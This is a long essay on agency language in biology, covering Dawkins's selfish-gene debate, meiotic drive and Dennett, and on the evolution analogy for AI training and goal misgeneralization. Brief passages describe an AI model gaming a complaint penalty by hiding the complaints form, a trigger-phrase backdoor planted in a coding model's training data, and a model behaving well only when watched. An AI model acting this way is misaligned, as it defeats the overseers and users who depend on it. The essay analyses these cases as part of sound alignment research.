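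In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two tests for an account of agency, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. Roughly, an account should show where agency fits among ordinary causes and why biologists can't explain things equally well without it. The second test seems harder to pass. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make a more modest case that doesn't require goal-based explanations to be indispensable. They say these explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses, but risk leaving things out.

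### Models and training as agents

Okasha's distinction also applies to model training. "The model seeks low loss" is type 1 because it treats the product of training as an agent, while "Training picks the model it wants" is type 2 because it treats the training process as one.

The type 2 sentence suggests that training looks over the possible models and takes the best, whereas gradient descent only changes one model a little at a time. (When engineers release the best of several finished models, they really are choosing, and no metaphor is needed.)

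Thinking like a planner can also mislead engineers, as it misled Wynne-Edwards. Suppose a company penalises a customer-service model for every complaint. The model could avoid the penalty by being more helpful or by making the complaints form hard to find, much as the beetles could have few adults without breeding less. The engineers may picture the more helpful model because that is how they would reduce complaints.

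The type 1 sentence is safer if the model has something like unity of purpose, meaning that its abilities and habits are there because they contributed to a single end. This is a reasonable starting assumption within one stage of ordinary training. The program adjusts every weight to lower the same loss, so nothing corresponds to the X chromosome that spreads while harming the fly.

Unity of purpose is less likely when different stages of training favor different behavior. Predicting text may teach a model to repeat a common misconception, because people often write it. Fact-checkers may later reward the model for correcting that misconception. If this later training only partly works, the model may answer a direct question correctly but still repeat the misconception in a story, and a single goal need not explain both behaviors.

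Outsiders can also interfere with a model's behaviour, as the fluke does with the ant's. Someone might slip examples into a coding model's training data that teach it to add a security hole whenever it sees a certain phrase. The model might otherwise serve its users well. An engineer who assumed that everything the model does serves one purpose would have trouble explaining the security hole, and would do better to look for the examples that taught the model to add it.

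Even if all of a model's parts served a single purpose, that wouldn't show that the model literally wants anything. A cactus's spines, roots and flowers may all contribute to its fitness, so it is useful to say that the cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, but nobody concludes that the cactus has desires. Similarly, if all the parts of a translation model are there because they made its translations more accurate, we can say it is trying to translate well without implying that it has desires.

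## The dispute over selfish genes

Biologists treat genes as agents too. The best-known example is *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins explained recent work by W. D. Hamilton, George Williams, Robert Trivers and John Maynard Smith to general readers. Much of that work was about how selection could favour altruism. A honeybee worker that stings a large animal usually dies, but the queen she defends carries many of the same genes and goes on laying eggs. A gene that makes workers sting can therefore spread, even though it kills some of the bees that carry it.

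### What "selfish" was supposed to mean

Dawkins defined selfishness by its effects. Something behaves altruistically if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfishly if it does the opposite. This definition doesn't involve motives, so it can apply to a gene. A gene survives as a line of copies, since any particular piece of DNA perishes with its cell. Dawkins used "gene" to mean any piece of chromosome that could last for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection. An animal's whole set of genes doesn't last that long, because sexual reproduction breaks it up. He called bodies "survival machines" for genes.

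He also allowed himself to write as if genes had conscious aims, provided that he could always "translate our sloppy language back into respectable terms". One sentence from the book shows what this involves. A gene for sexual reproduction, Dawkins wrote, "manipulates all the other genes for its own selfish ends". In respectable terms, this might read:

Some organisms had a genetic variant that made them reproduce sexually, and others had an alternative that made them reproduce asexually. Sexual reproduction passed on the other genes in new combinations, and because of this the sexual variant left more copies than its alternative, whether or not the other genes benefited.

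The translation contains no schemer, so the sentence passes Dawkins's test, but the translation is also much easier to doubt. A female who reproduces without sex passes all her genes to every offspring, while one who mates passes on only half, so the sexual variant starts with a disadvantage that something has to offset. In *The Law of the Jungle*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1978) reports that Dawkins later suggested a quite different explanation. Species that give up sex may adapt too slowly when conditions change, and die out. The phrase "selfish ends" makes the original sentence sound like an explanation, but the translation shows that the sentence leaves out how sex helped the variant to multiply.

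### Mackie, Midgley and Dawkins

Mackie's article recommended Dawkins's ideas to moral philosophers. It retold a model from *The Selfish Gene* about birds with dangerous ticks on their heads that they can't remove without help. Suckers groom any bird, Cheats accept grooming but never groom others, and Grudgers groom strangers but never again help a bird that has failed to return the favour. If there are only Suckers and Cheats, the Cheats take over, even if the ticks then wipe out the population. But if Grudgers start above a critical share of the population, the Cheats eventually disappear.

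Mackie noticed that this allows selection between groups. If several populations are isolated from one another, some may end up all Cheats and die of ticks, while others end up all Grudgers and survive. Dawkins, who had argued against group selection, agreed that this could happen but stressed that the populations had to be isolated.

Mackie also wrote that a Grudger is "rather like you and me", and that Suckers, who resemble saints, let Cheats prosper. He thought this supported Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality. He added that we can't simply apply conclusions from biological models to human life.

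The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked both men in *Gene-juggling* in 1979. "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous," she began. She argued that Dawkins misused the word and also moved from selfish genes to selfish people. In her view, that step required genes to have motives, an idea he admitted was a metaphor whenever anyone pressed him. She also thought his genetics was bad, because his argument seemed to need a separate gene for each piece of behaviour, whereas most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits.

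Midgley's most telling argument was that survival doesn't show that genes are selfish. Dawkins had compared genes to successful Chicago gangsters. Both have lasted in a highly competitive world, so he thought we could expect genes to be ruthlessly selfish. Midgley compared them instead to travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert. The travellers may have used up resources that would have saved others, but if they didn't know this, their survival shows only that they were strong.

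Dawkins's reply, *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981), was just as angry. He said that biologists had long defined selfishness by behaviour, and that by this definition even an oak tree could be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less. He added that nobody objects when physicists say that particles have "charm". He disapproved of egoism and doubted that human emotions are fundamentally selfish. Midgley had accused him of telling people that they are essentially gangsters, but he answered that the comparison was about genes and that he could equally have used a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England.

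He explained that many genes help to build an eye, and that "a gene for brown eyes" is shorthand for one that accounts for the difference in colour between people who have it and people who have an alternative. He compared genes to the words of a recipe. No crumb of a cake corresponds to a particular word, but changing one word can change the whole cake. There could even be a gene for reading in this sense, if some alternative to it prevented people from learning to read.

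In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper but kept her objections. She argued that a technical sense should be a narrower version of a word's ordinary meaning, and that the ordinary meaning of "selfish" centres on motives. Biologists could have said "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead. Many sentences about selfish genes also make sense, and sound familiar, if the reader takes "selfish" in the everyday way, whereas no one could confuse a quark's charm with a person's. Dawkins had also written of "ruthless selfishness" two pages before he gave his definition.

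### What the definition answers

The definition answers Midgley's charge that "selfish gene" is nonsense. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, a later defence, quotes the definition and concludes that there are no grounds for thinking the book's central message was about anyone's emotions. That conclusion goes a little too far, as the passages about people show.

The definition doesn't answer her later complaint that the word was badly chosen, though Mackie's accurate summary shows that careful readers could avoid being misled by it.

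Dawkins also called people selfish, and the technical definition does not justify this. "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish," he wrote in the first chapter. If "selfish" has its everyday meaning here, nothing about how genes spread supports the claim. If it has the technical meaning, the claim is that people are born tending to help themselves survive at others' expense. But a main lesson of the book is that selfish genes can produce altruistic animals, like the bee that dies defending her queen, so the claim doesn't follow on this reading either.

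Dawkins slipped again near the end of the book, where he wrote that pure, disinterested altruism "has no place in nature". The bee is altruistic by his own definition, so the sentence makes sense only if it is about motives, which he had said were not his subject. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006), he asked readers to mentally delete the "born selfish" sentence. Midgley was right about these passages but wrong that the whole argument depended on them, because the explanation of the bee's sting works without any claim about what people are like.

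On the genetics, Dawkins's account of "a gene for" a behaviour answers most of the charge. Selection requires only a genetic difference that affects behaviour, not one gene per behaviour. Midgley had objected that it would take about seventy generations of breeding to show that just two genes control how certain honeybees clear out diseased grubs, since each "gene" might be several neighbouring ones. Dawkins replied that this doesn't matter if the neighbours stay together long enough to be selected as a unit. Her point that a gene's effects depend on the other genes around it still stands.

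### Bookkeeping and causes

Midgley had quoted the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's objection that selection can't "see" genes and has to work through bodies. Dawkins answered that of course selection works through bodies, but that bodies die, while genes survive as copies because of what they do to bodies.

Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made a sharper version of the objection in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982). They argued that biologists can use a gene's average fitness to predict how common the gene will become, but that this average may only record the result of selection without identifying its cause.

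Their main example was the sickle-cell kind of case. Suppose again that organisms with one A and one B have fitness 2, and those with two copies of the same variant have fitness 1. If A makes up 30% of the copies, an A is paired with another A 30% of the time, so its average fitness is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7.

The average for B is 1.3, and the average for the population is 1.42. A's share therefore rises to 0.3 × 1.7/1.42, or about 36%. Counting whole organisms gives the same answer.

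Yet no organism has a fitness of 1.7. Replacing a B with an A helps an organism if its other copy is B and harms it if its other copy is A, so the figure is an average of opposite effects. When A and B are equally common, both average 1.5, and the gene-level accounts show no selection even though half the organisms are leaving twice as many offspring as the other half.

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in 1988 that a gene's partner is part of its environment. Biologists say that there was selection for dark wings in moths, even though dark wings hide a moth on sooty trees and expose it on clean ones. The evolutionary biologist David Haig gives a similar answer in *The Strategic Gene* (2012). For him, genes are whatever makes the difference between alternatives, and a gene's environment is everything the alternatives share, including other genes. The environment selects among the genes'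 effects and thereby among the genes.

This seems a good answer to the claim that genes can't be causes because their effects vary, but it doesn't show that focusing on genes always gives the best explanation. The quickest way to understand the A and B example is to notice that mixed pairs do best, which is a fact about organisms. Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that the same selection can have several adequate descriptions. Midgley noticed that Dawkins, too, conceded in parts of *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that gene selection might be only one way of looking at evolution.

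### A gene that spreads at its carriers' expense

Sober and Lewontin allowed that selection sometimes acts on single genes. The clearest cases are genes that bias their own transmission, a process biologists call meiotic drive. One example is the *t* haplotype, a block of genes in house mice. In breeding experiments, a male with one copy of *t* typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, and Dawkins gives a figure of up to 95%. A female with one copy passes it to the usual half. Some genes in the block impair the swimming of all the male's sperm, and another protects only the sperm that carry it.

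Many versions of *t* are lethal to embryos that inherit two copies. Let f be the share of adults that carry one copy, and take the transmission rate in males to be 95%. Then 0.95f of sperm and 0.5f of eggs carry *t*. If mating is random and carriers are otherwise as fertile as other mice, a fraction 0.475f² of embryos inherit two copies and die. Among the survivors, the share of carriers is

f′ = (1.45f − 0.95f²)/(1 − 0.475f²).

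While *t* is rare, the number of carriers grows by about 45% per generation.

| Generation | Adults carrying *t* | Share of their generation's embryos that die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 15 | 56% | 15% |
| 20 | 71% | 24% |
| Eventually | 77% | 28% |

The last column refers to the embryos that each generation of adults conceives. In generation 10, carriers lose about 12% of their embryos and other mice lose none, yet *t* keeps spreading. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and carrying *t* is negative, but biased inheritance outweighs it.

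Asking what would help *t* leave more copies gives the right prediction, whereas someone who asked only what benefits a mouse would expect *t* to disappear. The first question also directs attention to the sperm, where the bias arises. The averaging problem doesn't apply to this bias, because sperm with *t* outdo sperm without it inside the same male. Okasha's unity of purpose is missing here, since the mouse's other genes gain nothing from the bias and lose when embryos die.

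Wild populations, however, contain far fewer carriers than a model based only on the gene's advantage predicts. Lewontin and L. C. Dunn suggested in 1960 that mice live in small breeding groups, which often lose *t* by chance. Later work found that carrier males also do badly when a female mates with several males, because fewer of their sperm work properly. Explaining how common *t* is therefore requires facts about groups and individual mice as well as genes.

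### Does "selfish" add anything?

The physiologist Denis Noble argues that the word "selfish" has no testable content when applied to genes. In *The Music of Life* (2006), he rewrote a passage in which Dawkins describes genes swarming inside "lumbering robots" that they have created. In Noble's version, the genes are prisoners who depend on us to read their code. He challenged readers to think of an experiment that could show which version is right. In a 2011 paper, he added that "selfish" would be testable only if some property of a DNA sequence, other than its success in spreading, marked it as selfish. Otherwise, calling a successful gene selfish just repeats that it was successful.

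Noble is right about the two passages. Once translated, they describe the same facts, and Dawkins himself had written in *The Extended Phenotype* that he doubted any experiment could prove his claim. But the objection fails for *t*, because a researcher can test in the laboratory whether a gene gets into more than half of a male's offspring without knowing whether it is spreading in the wild. Biologists call such genes selfish genetic elements, and the evolutionary biologist J. Arvid Ågren treats them as one of the main successes of gene-level thinking.

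Haig's research provides another test. A mouse's father may not be the father of its mother's other pups, so leaving resources for those pups does less to spread the father's genes than the mother's. In 1989 Haig and Mark Westoby argued that selection could therefore favour genes that extract more from the mother when they come from the father. In 1991 experimenters reported that a gene for a growth factor, *Igf2*, is active in most of a mouse embryo's tissues only if it comes from the father. The result could easily have been the reverse, but pups that inherited a broken copy from their father weighed about 60% of normal at birth, while a broken copy from their mother made no difference.

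Noble could accept all this and still say that the prediction comes from facts about kinship and doesn't need the word "selfish". That seems correct, but his argument doesn't show that the gene-level theory behind the word is untestable.

The two sides also mean different things by "gene". Ågren, in *The gene's eye view of evolution*, describes a debate lasting more than half a century, with Maynard Smith and Hamilton on one side and Lewontin and Gould on the other. According to Areo's *Selfish Genery* (2022), a review of his book on the subject, much of the controversy arose because Williams and Dawkins thought of genes as information that gets copied, while molecular biologists were more interested in the details of DNA. Noble's demand for a special property of the DNA sequence makes sense if a gene is a molecule, but is less reasonable if a gene is any heritable difference that lasts,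 because very different sequences could then spread for the same reason.

### The fiftieth anniversary

Dawkins (2026) wrote a new epilogue for the anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* about the book's continuing relevance. The journalist Andrew Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, quotes its distinction between genomics, which studies what genes actually are, and genetics, which studies how inherited traits pass down the generations. Dawkins counts himself among the geneticists. He has also said that the theory could hold on planets whose genes have no connection with DNA.

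Brown thinks the book is true if readers accept that it doesn't use "selfish" and "gene" in their usual senses. He finds two technical senses of "selfish" in it. A gene can be selfish because it spreads at the expense of some of its carriers, as in the bee, or merely because it is distinct enough for selection to act on. Noble's complaint is strongest against the second, weaker sense, since it covers every gene that selection can favour. Brown mainly criticises Dawkins for dividing the world into replicators, which get copied, and vehicles, the bodies that carry them. Following the philosopher David Hull, Brown treats being copied and being selected as roles that one thing can play at once, as the first self-copying molecules did, since they had no separate bodies.

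Most anniversary assessments were favorable. In *Cinquant'anni di egoismo*, an Italian version of a *New Scientist* article, Hooper (2026) judged that the book's central thesis still holds despite fifty years of progress in genetics. Weir (2026), in *Crystallising Darwinism*, called the book an essential explanation of how life evolved, and Ågren, in *Science*, called it essential reading.

The historian Nathaniel Comfort disagreed in *Nature*. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) writes in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50* that Comfort thinks the book is outdated and prefers the "extended evolutionary synthesis", whose supporters want to replace or enlarge the standard theory that combines natural selection with Mendelian genetics. Coyne rejects Comfort's view. They disagree mostly about whether the standard theory is adequate, a larger question than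 whether Dawkins chose a good metaphor.

Brewer (2025), in *On Dawkins*, attributes Dawkins's influence to changing how people think about genes and selection rather than to experiments or new data. This description is fair, and it needn't be a criticism, since Haig and Westoby's argument was also a new way of thinking about genes and led to predictions that experimenters could check.

In *The Selfish Gene at 50*, Tanghe (2025) calls Dawkins's book both a "milestone" and a "millstone". He thinks Dawkins's original version of the theory has remained unusually influential, whereas new theories usually develop beyond the work that made them famous. He also argues that Dawkins's message was sound but that he advanced it for the wrong reason, as an argument against group selection.

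Mackie's birds show why that argument fails. If isolated populations of Cheats die out and populations of Grudgers survive, the Grudger gene becomes more common. Gene-level accounts record this increase correctly, but they would look the same if each Grudger had outbred its neighbours, so a biologist has to study the groups to find out whether their survival or extinction caused the increase.

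## From what evolution favoured to what organisms want

Dawkins's step from selfish genes to people who are "born selfish" is one case of a more general inference:

1. Natural selection favoured X.
2. The products of selection for X pursue X.
3. So organisms pursue X.

To "pursue" X here means to have X as a goal, so that an organism which learned that its behaviour no longer led to X would tend to change the behaviour. The first line is about a process and the last is about its products. People seldom state the line that connects them, perhaps because it looks much less plausible when written down.

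### Sweetness, contraception and parental love

Ripe fruit and honey taste sweet because they contain sugar, and the energy in sugar helped people's ancestors survive. Selection favoured getting that energy, but many people choose sucralose, an artificial sweetener, because it supplies almost none.

Contraception is a similar case. Sexual desire spread because sex led to children, but couples use contraception to have sex without having children. Most men also never consider donating sperm, though a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be very keen to do so, since a child he never meets carries as many of his genes as one he raises.

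The anthropologist Donald Symons and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explained such cases by redescribing what organisms do. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides described organisms as executors of adaptations rather than maximisers of fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for earlier organisms. An organism executes an adaptation when it does what the trait makes it do in its present circumstances, whether or not this still helps anyone reproduce.

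Symons argued that a general-purpose mechanism for maximising fitness is impossible, because no general kind of behaviour maximises it. Behaviour that raises a salmon's fitness would kill a sparrow, and behaviour that raises an infant's fitness would be useless to its mother. Selection can only favour mechanisms for particular tasks, such as finding certain foods or attracting certain mates.

*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds a reason why evolution produced desires for things close at hand. An ape can't foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will survive the winter. But it can taste fat, so an ape that enjoys fat gets the benefit without foreseeing it. Modern people can understand how eating fat leads to having grandchildren, but understanding this hasn't made grandchildren the only thing they want.

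The inference from what evolution favoured to what organisms want is more reliable for parental love. Selection favoured caring for offspring, and most parents do want their children to thrive. Few would take a pill that made them feel sure their children were well while the children starved, so their goal is the children's welfare and not just a pleasant feeling.

Selection favoured parental attachments because they mostly benefited the parents' own offspring, but the attachments are to a smell or to a particular child. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb soon after birth and drives other lambs away, but shepherds can often get her to accept an orphan by dressing it in her dead lamb's skin. Human parents love adopted children, and parents who learned that a hospital had swapped two babies would probably go on loving the child they had raised.

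Parental love also competes with other desires. Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, quotes research on foraging societies in which parents could not carry or feed every child. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things, and that how much they want children depends on circumstances. Farming families, for example, want more children because children are useful workers.

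### When the inference succeeds

The inference from "evolution favoured X" to "organisms want X" is most likely to succeed if the organisms can recognise X, and if their ancestors often met cases in which X occurred without its usual signs or the signs occurred without X. Sick children sometimes lie quietly, so a parent who responded only to crying would have lost some of them. Selection could therefore favour parents who kept track of how the child was doing. But no ancestor encountered sucralose, so selection could not favour a sense of taste that could tell it from sugar.

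The inference can also give correct predictions when its conclusion is false. In a forest without artificial sweeteners, an animal that seeks sweetness will find energy, so a naturalist who believes that the animal wants energy will usually predict correctly which trees it visits. The mistake shows only when the animal is offered something sweet that provides no energy, such as sucralose.

### Dennett's coin detector and his robot

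Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thought that our purposes are real but that we get them from natural selection, much as a machine gets its purposes from its makers. He was arguing against the view that only minds have original "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way thoughts, words and desires are about things. On that view, a shopping list is about milk only because a person uses it that way.

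Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), begins with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a certain state, which we can describe as meaning "this is a quarter". If a metal slug produces the same state, the machine has made an error. Some Panamanian quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as quarters. If the machine moves to Panama and its new owners chose it for accepting quarter-balboas, then accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, Dennett argued that if a frog's descendants lived in a zoo and ate only pellets, selection for catching pellets would over time change what the signal in their brains means.

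In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett extended the argument to people by imagining someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years. A fixed site might run out of power or become dangerous, so the sleeper has a large robot built to carry the capsule around. The robot has to find energy, notice threats and decide when to move. Other sleepers' robots may compete for the same supplies, so it also has to judge when to cooperate and when to distrust an offer. Nobody can foresee every decision it will face over four centuries, so it has to form plans that its designer never thought of.

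A philosopher who believes in original intentionality has to say that all the robot's purposes are derived from the sleeper. But Dennett, following Dawkins, thought that our bodies are survival machines for genes, just as the robot is for the sleeper, so if the robot's purposes are derived, ours are too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed this as too radical. He thought everyone accepted the underlying biology, which is that bodies come from a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes.

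"Interests" is in quotation marks because genes have no purposes; gene variants that built better bodies left more copies. The sleeper, by contrast, has a purpose before the robot exists and gives the robot a job that serves it. So calling the robot's purpose "derived" means that it came from another purpose, while calling ours "derived" means that it came from a history without purposes. Dennett could accept this difference, because he wanted to show that real purposes can come from a mindless process. But the difference rules out the conclusion that our genes' purposes are genuine and ours are copies.

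Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that Dennett needs selection to explain why an organism has its traits. Many philosophers deny that it does, for much the same reason that Cummins gave about the contractile vacuole. Karen Neander answers that selection repeated over many generations does help to explain such traits, because each round affects which later mutations have something to build on. Dennett could also reply, as selected-effects theorists do, that he only needs to explain why a whole population has minds. Nanay also argues that even if selection partly explains why people have minds, that alone doesn't make their intentionality derived.

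### Purposes of one's own

A person's purpose can have an outside origin and still be their own. Suppose parents want their daughter to be rich and make her practise the piano because they have heard that concert pianists earn well. She comes to love music and takes a badly paid job teaching it. Her parents' plan explains why she loves music, but it doesn't make wealth her goal, and she isn't mistaken about what she really wants when she turns down a better salary.

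Dennett's robot could be in the same position. Suppose it finds after three hundred years that the sleeper has died. By then it has spent a century protecting a settlement of other robots, and it goes on doing so. Its history explains how it became able to care about the settlement, but it can no longer serve the purpose it was designed for.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich built a programme of self-improvement on this idea in *The Robot's Rebellion*. He urged people to define their own goals through careful reasoning, even when those goals conflict with the interests of the genes and ideas that use people to copy themselves. Prospect's review of the book, *What drives the human*, gives the example of contraception, which frustrates the goal that genes "meant" sexual pleasure to serve. Another review, also called *The Robot's Rebellion*, asks whether we can separate our own purposes from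 what we have been "designed" to want.

We probably can't become independent of evolution if that requires purposes with no evolutionary history, since the wish to be independent must have a history too. But rebellion is a misleading picture anyway, because there is no ruler to rebel against. A couple using contraception are choosing between their own desires, such as those for sex, sleep, money and children. The choice is theirs because it depends on what they care about.

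### From "evolution wants" to "we ought"

The claim that evolution wants us to have children doesn't imply that we ought to have them, although some people argue that it does. Other people's wants can give us reasons to act because someone is disappointed or worse off if we ignore them, but natural selection can't be disappointed. The claim means only that traits which led to more surviving children became more common, and no duty follows from that without a moral premise.

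David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Here the missing premise would be something like "people ought to do whatever helped their ancestors reproduce". Hardly anyone would accept it, since it would justify infanticide wherever that helped parents raise their other children. The opposite argument, that parental love is worth less because it spread by copying genes, also needs a hidden premise. Facts about evolution can still matter to ethics, as other facts do. Someone who cares about children's health and knows how strongly people crave sugar has a reason to keep sweets out of a school canteen.

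### The argument that training will miss its target

Some writers on AI draw the opposite inference. They argue that evolution aimed at fitness but humans don't want fitness, so an AI that engineers train to want one thing will end up wanting another. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave an influential early account of the problem. It distinguished the objective a training process uses to score a model from the objective the model itself may come to pursue, and used evolution and humans as an illustration.

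Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devoted a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to the argument. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson summarises it as the claim that knowing a mind came from natural selection or from training on data tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. On this view, someone who knew only how humans evolved would have struggled to foresee their taste for ice cream and sucralose, or their use of contraception.

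Without goal words, the argument might read:

- Heritable traits that led to more surviving offspring than their alternatives became more common.
- Some of these traits were desires, such as the desire for sex, that usually led to offspring in the conditions of the time.
- Conditions changed, and people with the same desires now often act in ways that lead to fewer offspring.
- Training changes a model according to how its outputs score in training. A trained model may therefore have tendencies that scored well then and would score badly in new conditions.

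Nobody intended humans to want fitness, so humans didn't miss a target by not wanting it. Training is different because engineers, like breeders, do intend a result.

The remaining argument, that a model may come to pursue something other than what earned its reward, is sound. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin show this more directly. The argument can't show that training must produce such a mismatch, and humans are a counterexample, since a few people probably do want to spread their genes as widely as they can. It also doesn't show how often mismatches will occur or how large they will be. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares himself separates two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things. The second, stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human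 values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

Hanson's summary also seems to overstate how hard the prediction was. Someone who knew that human ancestors benefited from sugar and fat could have guessed that people would like a food with plenty of both. They would not have guessed that the food would be frozen, and they would have needed some chemistry to foresee sucralose. So we can predict some of what a mind will want from its history, but not reliably enough to depend on when a mistake would do great harm.

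### Was fitness ever what selection favoured?

Sotala objects to the starting point, that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He argues, as Kimbrough did, that fitness measures how strong selection is. He imagines breeding moths for light wings. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a variant for lightness, 48 have one and 16 have none. He breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, choosing the moths that look light to him. The variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. He was breeding for lightness, and the variant's higher fitness relative to its rival measures how strongly he favoured it, so it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

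Sotala argues that selection in the wild favours different traits at different times. Soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to light ones. People still have the particular traits that selection favoured in humans, such as caring for children. An AI that engineers trained consistently towards one thing should then be even more likely to keep its goal than humans were.

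In a comment on Sotala's essay, leogao replied that the breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore describe what stays constant in natural selection better than any colour does. He also pointed out that a fixed objective can still reward different behaviour over time. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against other programs may win with a tactic early in training, then lose with it once its opponents have learned the defence.

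Sotala is right that "fitness" is not a trait that selection could favour. But the same point applies to training, where reward is a score and the program reinforces particular behaviour. The rule for giving rewards in CoinRun never changed, and the agents still learned to run to the end of the level. A constant objective isn't enough to make agents learn the intended goal if a different goal would earn the same score throughout training.

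In his reply to leogao, Sotala accepted a weaker form of the evolution argument, that a behaviour need not keep serving the end that explains its existence. He rejected only the stronger form, that we should expect behaviour to depart from that end beyond recognition. Most people still want children, food and company, as their ancestors did, but a lasting desire can lead to very new behaviour. People have always feared disease, but that fear has led them to vaccinate only in the last few centuries. The survival of old desires is therefore limited reassurance about what a more capable system will do.

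### Learning rules and weights

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and training work on different things. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain's rewards and ways of learning. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and nearly all of what it learned is lost when it dies. Assuming a conservative two updates a second, Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, compared with a single round of selection. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly sets the weights that produce a model's behaviour.

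Pope therefore compares a modern person to a new training run, not to a model that engineers trained in one environment and used in another. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it, so her learning uses new data. Evolution didn't correct the result, as an engineer could. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't attach rewards to it. Human values appear throughout a language model's training data, so training can attach rewards to them.

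This is the best objection to using evolution as evidence about how far a model's goals will end up from the intended ones, but it doesn't show that training will produce the intended goals. In the maze experiment with the red line and the yellow gem, the agents could see both colour and shape, and training happened to make them follow colour. Having the right concept makes the right goal possible but doesn't guarantee it. A model may use the concept of honesty to predict what honest people write without being honest itself.

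Pope adds that if we understand why human abilities grew so quickly, and the cause is absent from AI development, we shouldn't mention evolution at all when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's rule is reasonable for evidence, since if rusty bolts made one bridge fall, that is weak evidence that a bridge without bolts will fall. But an illustration only has to show that something can happen, and the human case does that.

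### Counting people

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution had something like a goal and says evolution achieved it. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, he puts humans above 10,000. He judges success by this score, so it doesn't matter to him that people rarely think about fitness. If intelligence usually broke the link between brains and reproduction, he would expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any.

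Critics in the comments replied that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not its number of copies. A gene that helps its carriers slightly but makes every member of the species reproduce less will therefore spread, as the defectors did, even if the species dies out. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and would eventually work against such a gene. The critics thought this kind of selection is far weaker. They added that if we may declare an extreme result to have been the goal all along, every process would count as reaching its goal.

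That last reply seems right. Cannell's figures also describe a population, and they don't show what its members want. The human population grew so fast in the last two centuries largely because fewer children died, and the people who built sewers and gave vaccinations were trying to prevent disease, not to multiply their genes.

His argument is still useful because it shows that a process can keep producing a result even though its products don't want that result. Engineers might be content with a model that reliably gave good medical advice for some reason of its own. But they would need to know how long that reason would keep leading to good advice, and birth rates show that such links can weaken. Even a commenter who defended Cannell's view granted that fertility is below replacement level in many developed countries, though the commenter expected groups with higher fertility to take their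 place.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares's book prompted a further reply, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, which compares training for a particular task to breeding animals. Breeders made dogs friendly to people by choosing which dogs to breed from based on their behaviour, and they could change their standards when they didn't like the results. If training is like this, a sheepdog's willingness to herd is more relevant to it than humans' indifference to fitness.

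Dog breeding resembles training more closely than natural selection does in the respect that matters most, because somebody is watching and choosing. But a breeder can choose dogs only by the behaviour people see. A dog that is gentle because it likes children and a dog that is gentle because its owner is in the room will both pass. The breeder can tell them apart by leaving the room and watching through a window.

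## From what training rewards to what a model does and wants

Engineers can train the same model again with one thing changed, whereas a breeder can't raise the same puppy twice. Engineers can also examine the numbers inside the model, though these are hard to interpret. Researchers have used both methods to check two common inferences about language models: that a model trained with rewards must want reward, and that a model trained to predict the next word can only be predicting the next word.

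### Reward as a signal and as a goal

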